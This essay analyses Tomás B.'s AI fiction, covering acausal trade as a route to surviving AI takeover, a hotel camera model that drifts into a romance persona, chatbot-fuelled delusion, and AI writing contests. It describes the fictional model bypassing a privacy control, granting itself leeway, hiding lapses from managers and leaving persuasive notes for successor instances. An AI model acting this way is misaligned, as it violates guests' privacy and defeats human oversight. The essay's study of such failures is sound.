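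The narrator also praises his master constantly while helping to poison him. His friend sends him a way to purify ink that leaves a sweet-tasting residue, which is dangerous to children. The master then develops gout and calls for wine, which Jessica, a newly bought slave who is probably a child, is glad to serve. Lead acetate tastes sweet, and lead poisoning can cause gout. The narrator describes his master's mood as "saturnine", a word long associated with lead.

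Meanwhile the friend's sister helps to spread a scandal about Jessica, and the master, who has no heir, agrees to marry the sister to quiet it. The slaves plan to give a wedding gift once the marriage is too old to annul. The narrator begs his friend not to let the sister free them, but he means the opposite.

The letters conceal the women's learning as well. The narrator says he would never dare to teach his lover Phoebe to read, but hints that she already can. Visitors aren't allowed to meet the sickly Julian, only his sister Elizabeth, who explains his theories remarkably well. One reader concluded that Julian doesn't exist. If so, a woman devised the best method in a field where men like the master would throw out her books.

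That reader had also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to analyse the story in depth. All three identified the murder plot but didn't recognise Belial as AI. Each missed other things too, and only one named the poison. Another reader suspected that the models had noticed more than they said and were avoiding taboo subjects. Linch, whose favourite this is, also struggled with it and had to reread it several times. Linch complains that Tomás B.'s sparse detail sometimes leaves even dedicated readers unsure what is going on. The sparse detail is justified at least in this story, because the letters have to hide their meaning from anyone who intercepts them.

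### Trade without contact

*Lobsang's Children* is about a different kind of hidden trade, acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other. According to the reference entry *Acausal Trade*, each may lack direct evidence that the other exists. Linch writes that the child narrator calls his secret diary "Susan", after the only friend he was ever allowed to have, and uses it to record his meditations and his enquiries into his family and acausal trade.

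The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two players who consider only what their own choice causes will both defect and get 1 each. But suppose a player thinks the other reasons in much the same way and will make the same choice with probability *p*. Cooperating then scores 3*p* on average and defecting scores *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A strictly causal reasoner rejects this calculation because choosing to cooperate doesn't make the other player cooperate.

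Captive humans could benefit from a trade of this kind. Somewhere there may be a civilisation that built its AI safely and would reward distant AIs that spare their makers. An AI that predicted this might spare its own makers without ever making contact. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* includes this among the reasons people might survive, provided the AI cares about such arrangements at all. How an AI makes decisions would matter a great deal, as *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* explains:

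- Under causal decision theory, the AI spares people only if it expects this to cause something it wants.
- Under evidential decision theory, it does whatever would be the best news about its prospects. Mercy might be good news, but so might ruthlessness.
- Under functional decision theory, it chooses as if for every agent that reasons the same way, which gives it the strongest motive to spare its makers.

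Sceptics ask why distant benefactors would spend resources on these humans in particular when they could spend them on so many other things. The same reasoning could apply to threats, in which an AI harms people because somebody elsewhere wants leverage. The *Notes* post calls this unlikely but says the result would probably be worse than death.

### Whether the characters act

Linch also complained that Tomás B.'s characters see their world sharply but are too unwilling to act on it. A commenter replied that the characters have no workable strategy. A superintelligence runs the world of *The Origami Men*, and the people in *Our Beloved Monsters* have lost their independence to AI. The recluse's friend in *OffVermillion* could perhaps keep him away from his virtual world for a few months. The commenter granted that the engineer in *The Company Man* is well placed to make a difference, but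 he doesn't work on alignment. Another reply mentioned Esther, who hesitates over the one key that might matter.

Someone, apparently Linch, replied that the characters' behaviour makes sense in their circumstances, but that Tomás B. chose those circumstances. The same person added that the people in *The Distaff Texts* get a lot done despite their disadvantages.

They do, but their opponent is a vain man who does the opposite of what he is told and can't read between the lines. A superintelligence would have understood the letters at once. Alex isn't passive either. He attacks one origami man, follows another to the end of the sky and writes down what he learns, but none of this frees anyone. The complaint fits *The Company Man* better, since people are still in charge for most of that story and the narrator has a shutdown script ready before he needs it.

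## Language models as narrators, confidants and rival writers

The narrator of *Customer Satisfaction Opportunities* is a cheap open-source model with a boring job, unlike the minds in *The Origami Men*, which are far beyond human understanding. A Chinese hedge fund trained it, and the Four Points Hotel in San Diego uses it to watch the security cameras for threats, inefficiency and "customer satisfaction opportunities" (CSOs), such as a free drink for an unhappy guest.

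At first it is unpleasantly efficient. It recognises a guest called Damion Prescott by his face, looks up his school records and finds a forum where women share pictures of him from a dating app. It classes him as a "tier C high-value client" because he is handsome and rich, then clears its memory and goes back to watching an empty lobby.

Then Olivia Madison sits down in the restaurant window and nervously checks her appearance on her phone. The model finds this endearing, but notices that its instructions leave no room for such feelings. It suspects it has absorbed too much romantic fiction. It then reasons that it should keep caring how the date turns out, because a couple falling in love in the window might bring in customers.

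Olivia's date, Damion, looks sad for a moment when he mentions visiting someone that afternoon. The model finds his fiancée's obituary, then uses a bug in a note-taking service to read a private letter he wrote to her after she died. It decides this isn't really hacking, and promotes him to tier A to give itself more leeway to help the couple. Olivia's laugh reminds him of his fiancée, and he walks out anyway.

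Some weeks later the model sees Damion and Olivia in the lobby and has champagne sent over. Damion is in the middle of leaving her. He says he used her "like an anesthetic", and a waitress runs up and hands Olivia both glasses. The engineer in *The Company Man* uses irony in much the same way that Damion used Olivia. The model notices that part of it cared about something other than CSOs. It no longer wants to, so it deletes both profiles. When Olivia next appears, she is drunk and the model has no record of her. It rates her face in the 99th percentile and prepares to have the barman cut her off.

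### How a camera monitor turns into a romance narrator

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and the story's drift follows from that in four steps.

1. To predict web fiction well, the model has to learn how its narrators sound, along with thousands of other voices.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, makes the obedient monitor its usual voice. The other voices remain, and a cheap job may not hold the model firmly to the default.
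3. A nervous beauty and a grieving stranger are much commoner in romances than in security logs, so the scene itself makes a romantic continuation more likely.
4. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the text it is continuing. Once it has called Olivia a "relatable protagonist", another sentence of that kind fits better than a report on table nine.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of continuing as a romance narrator, and each romantic detail is three times as common in romances as in security logs. Five details multiply the odds by 243, from 1:99 to 243:99, which is a chance of about 71%. (A real model doesn't contain two neatly separate voices, so this is only a rough picture.)

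Clearing the memory doesn't bring the chance back to 1%, because the model has been saving its prose in the customers' profiles, and the next instance reads them as soon as it recognises a face. Three times an instance finds the strange notes and decides to tell a manager, but it looks up the other half of the couple first, and reading on makes it as infatuated as the instance that wrote them. No human reads the profiles, and the model has no colleague who could judge the notes without falling for them.

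The story's term for this is a "personality attractor", a character that a model tends to slide into and then stay in. Researchers also study the general problem. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues listed in Gwern's *‘newest links’ tag*, is about stabilising the default persona of language models.

Several of the narrator's actions would look alarming in an incident report. It gets around a privacy control, gives itself more freedom to act (an instrumental goal), hides its lapses from the manager and leaves notes that win over its successors. The machine in a takeover story has a lasting goal, and therefore a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, but this narrator wants Olivia to be happy only while romantic text is in front of it. It never seeks computing power, and it resets itself when it feels guilty. The hotel could have ended the affair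 by having someone read one profile. However, a test for secret plans the day before would have found nothing, because the model had none until Olivia sat down.

### How accurate is it?

Linch calls this story "very technically accurate" and praises Tomás B. for leaving the science in the background instead of explaining it. The story's portrayal of how models behave supports the claim well. The saved notes are the best detail, since they explain how an obsession could persist after a reset without any mysterious inner self. Two instances also diagnose themselves in almost the same words, as one would expect if the explanation is a stock phrase that the model produces whenever it detects something odd in its own output. The diagnosis may be right, but the model's statement is poor evidence for it, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause.

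A LessWrong reader suspected a different cause, joking that the hedge fund had trained its model on the output of Claude, Anthropic's model, as the reader believed many Chinese developers did. This would explain why the narrator keeps consulting its "ethical framework" while it reads a stranger's letter. It could have picked up the scruples from Claude and the swooning from fan sites. (Much of the other discussion, to one commenter's dismay, was about whether the "é" in "fiancée" displayed slightly too large.)

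The hardware is less convincing. The cameras can read a text message on Olivia's phone and see her pupils dilate from across a restaurant, which seems beyond ordinary security cameras.

Tomás B. is also careful with small details in *The Company Man*. Esther says she won't worry about the inner life of anything with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than DANNet. One reader took this for a joke about the philosopher Daniel Dennett, until Tomás B. explained that DANNet was a real network with about as many connections as a shrimp has synapses. DANNet won image-recognition contests around 2011. But the same story never explains its scoring rule, which is a much larger gap. Linch is right that Tomás B. is hard to catch in an error, but this is partly because Tomás B. leaves out the engineering that nobody knows how to do.

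### Prompts and confessions

*Our Beloved Monsters* is told through what a human types, half prompts and half confessions. A commenter on *Tomas Bjartur* says its characters enter "AI psychosis", a loose popular term for delusions that begin or worsen during long, intense use of chatbots.

Combining prompts with confession suits stories about AI takeover. Someone who types a prompt gives an order and judges the result, while someone who confesses admits a fault and waits to be judged. Putting the two side by side lets a writer show a person handing over chores, then secrets, and finally the authority to say what is true, without a narrator to explain it. The person also seems very lonely, because the story's most intimate sentences are addressed to software.

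OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a similar case. Micky Small, a screenwriter, was using ChatGPT to outline and workshop screenplays when, in the spring of 2025, it wrote that it had been with her "through lifetimes" and was her scribe. She thought this was crazy, but the chatbot kept making such claims and told her that she was 42,000 years old. She spent two months in what OPB calls a rabbit hole before she started to find her way out.

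A clinical psychologist has described the usual danger as confirmation bias, in which a chatbot reflects the user's own view, and the user finds this soothing, talks to it more and becomes more convinced. Small's account doesn't quite fit, because the first strange idea wasn't hers. The drift in *Customer Satisfaction Opportunities* may be a better model. In a conversation full of screenplays, a chatbot could easily start continuing a story while its user thinks it is stating facts. This is a guess about Small's case, but if it is right, the hotel's monitor and the confidant go wrong in the same way, although Olivia never reads what the model writes about her.

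*OffVermillion* doesn't seem to depend on deception. The same commenter compares the protagonist's friend to a hikikomori, a Japanese word for someone who withdraws almost completely from social life. Arguing about what is real wouldn't help the friend, since he may know which world is real and still prefer the more beautiful one.

### The toaster and the bagel

In *That Mad Olympiad*, machines make better art than people do, and almost nobody reads human writing for pleasure. According to Linch, talented children enter "distilling" competitions, in which they imitate AI prose as well as they can. The name jokingly refers to distillation in machine learning, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of another, with the children in the role of the smaller model.

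The narrator says one boy writes better than any human did before 2028, but still worse than the family toaster. The narrator once asked the toaster to write the first chapter of the autobiography of a bagel it had just browned. "I was crying by the third paragraph," the narrator recalls, and the bagel's brave attitude to its short life is still a comfort when things are hard. The narrator then ate the bagel with cream cheese, feeling bad about it but "pretty hungry."

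Linch thinks the joke represents the whole story. If writing matters for its effect on a reader, the toaster wins, and it is hard to see why anybody should read the boy instead. But if fine prose about an inner life gave something its worth, eating the bagel would have been an atrocity, which nobody believes. The toaster wrote well about an inner life the bagel didn't have. The children do have inner lives, however badly they describe them, so their worth can't depend on the competition.

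This comforts them more as people than as writers. Chess players kept their audience after computers overtook them because spectators enjoy watching two people struggle, but readers usually want the book, not to watch someone write it. The Olympiad turns writing into a sport, which gives the children rivals and rankings again, but they win by sounding as little like themselves as possible.

### The last prodigy

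In April 2026, Linch judged language models considerably worse than the best human writers but catching up quickly, and thought it inevitable that the models would overtake those writers in one year or several. Linch wrote that Tomás B. "might well be our last writing prodigy", because the models could do so before he has had time to become great. Linch hoped that they might take a little longer to match a gift for voice and for other people's inner lives, but admitted that they already imitate voices fairly well.

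Judges were asking similar questions before then. A 2024 competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepted human, machine and mixed work. Its head judge, Park (2026), writes in *Creative Writing and AI* that her panel had to consider whether AI would make human writing obsolete and whether anyone could tell human and machine writing apart.

The Unslop contest of 2026 was a more direct test, since it asked for fiction by language models that wasn't "slop", an insult for careless machine output. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026) judged the results, on first impression, to be neither slop nor especially good, and added that this was also true of much human fiction. Gwern did not mind having spent time on the best entries and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading. Someone on another forum who skimmed the finalists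 saw little improvement over what a model produces from a single request. ChatGPT rated the work very highly, which The Common Reader took as a sign that AI will have its own taste.

In one of the semifinalists, by Horst (2026), a man looks at a service that will build a model of his mother from recordings. The form has a field for which version of her the software should favour in doubtful cases, and the choices are warm, difficult, stranger and other. The idea is sharp, and many human writers would be glad to have had it. The prose around it is more mannered, with a silence that begins "to do the work of an answer".

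Gwern found that many of the stories could be read as allegories about AI, often about a chatbot's powerlessness, though most of the judges hadn't noticed this as they read. The prompts had produced stories ranging from urban horror to martial-arts comedy, so the common theme didn't come from the assignment. Gwern suspects that small biases accumulate over many words and revisions until a story settles into the model's recurring themes. Something very similar happens in *Customer Satisfaction Opportunities*, with romance instead of AI. Gwern's finding supports Linch's claim about accuracy but gives some reason to doubt the one about obsolescence, since unintentionally returning to the same subject is a serious limitation in a writer.

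By contrast, a scandal over literary prizes involved suspicions that a model had written a winning story. *Like sunrise over a sink*, a blog post about a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, takes its title from the winning story's description of a girl's smile. The blogger thought the story looked machine-made but warned that a false accusation would do harm. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* says that models habitually join something abstract to something physical, as in a fact that feels "like a small warm animal". The article says this isn't necessarily bad writing, and that models do it because their training rewarded it as good.

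Either the accusation is true and a respected panel preferred a machine's story to those of the people who entered, or a human wrote the story and readers no longer believe it. The scholars in *The Distaff Texts* have the same difficulty deciding who or what wrote a text, and a peculiar style doesn't settle the question for them or for modern readers. Even if the accusation were proven, it would show only that a model can beat the other entries in one contest, while Linch's prediction is about the best writers alive.

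Tomás B. seems to have compared a model's writing with his own by posting a story that it wrote using his work as a guide. One reader found it decently engaging but thought it sounded like Claude, because the ending was too happy, technology was allowed to be good, and nobody was complicit in a system they hated. The reader joked that the model had sent his protagonist to therapy. Another thought the story petered out in a way his don't. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* on Gwern's site lists a similar verdict on a different writer. In a 2026 piece, artifex0 answered "Not Very" to the question of how close models like Anthropic's Fable are to copying the essayist Scott Alexander's style.

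Weaker writers have more to fear from language models. A programmer on LessWrong complained that models nearly always do the most predictable thing, but thought one very short machine-written story was better than most of the unsolicited work publishers used to receive. In a competition the Municipal Library of Prague held over three rounds from 2023 to 2025, AI tools helped amateurs who lacked some of the necessary skills. Experienced writers got worse results when they used the tools directly in their writing.

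Linch said in April 2026 that language models wrote better than many amateurs but not as well as the best writers. How long that gap will last is unclear. The models' happy endings may come from training them to be pleasant assistants. If so, a developer who wanted a gloomier novelist could train one.

But "last prodigy" is a stronger claim than that. A prodigy is someone astonishingly good for their age, even if a machine is better. The boy in *That Mad Olympiad* writes better than everyone who lived before 2028, including Tomás B., so the story has at least one prodigy after him. Few people would read the boy's work for pleasure, though.
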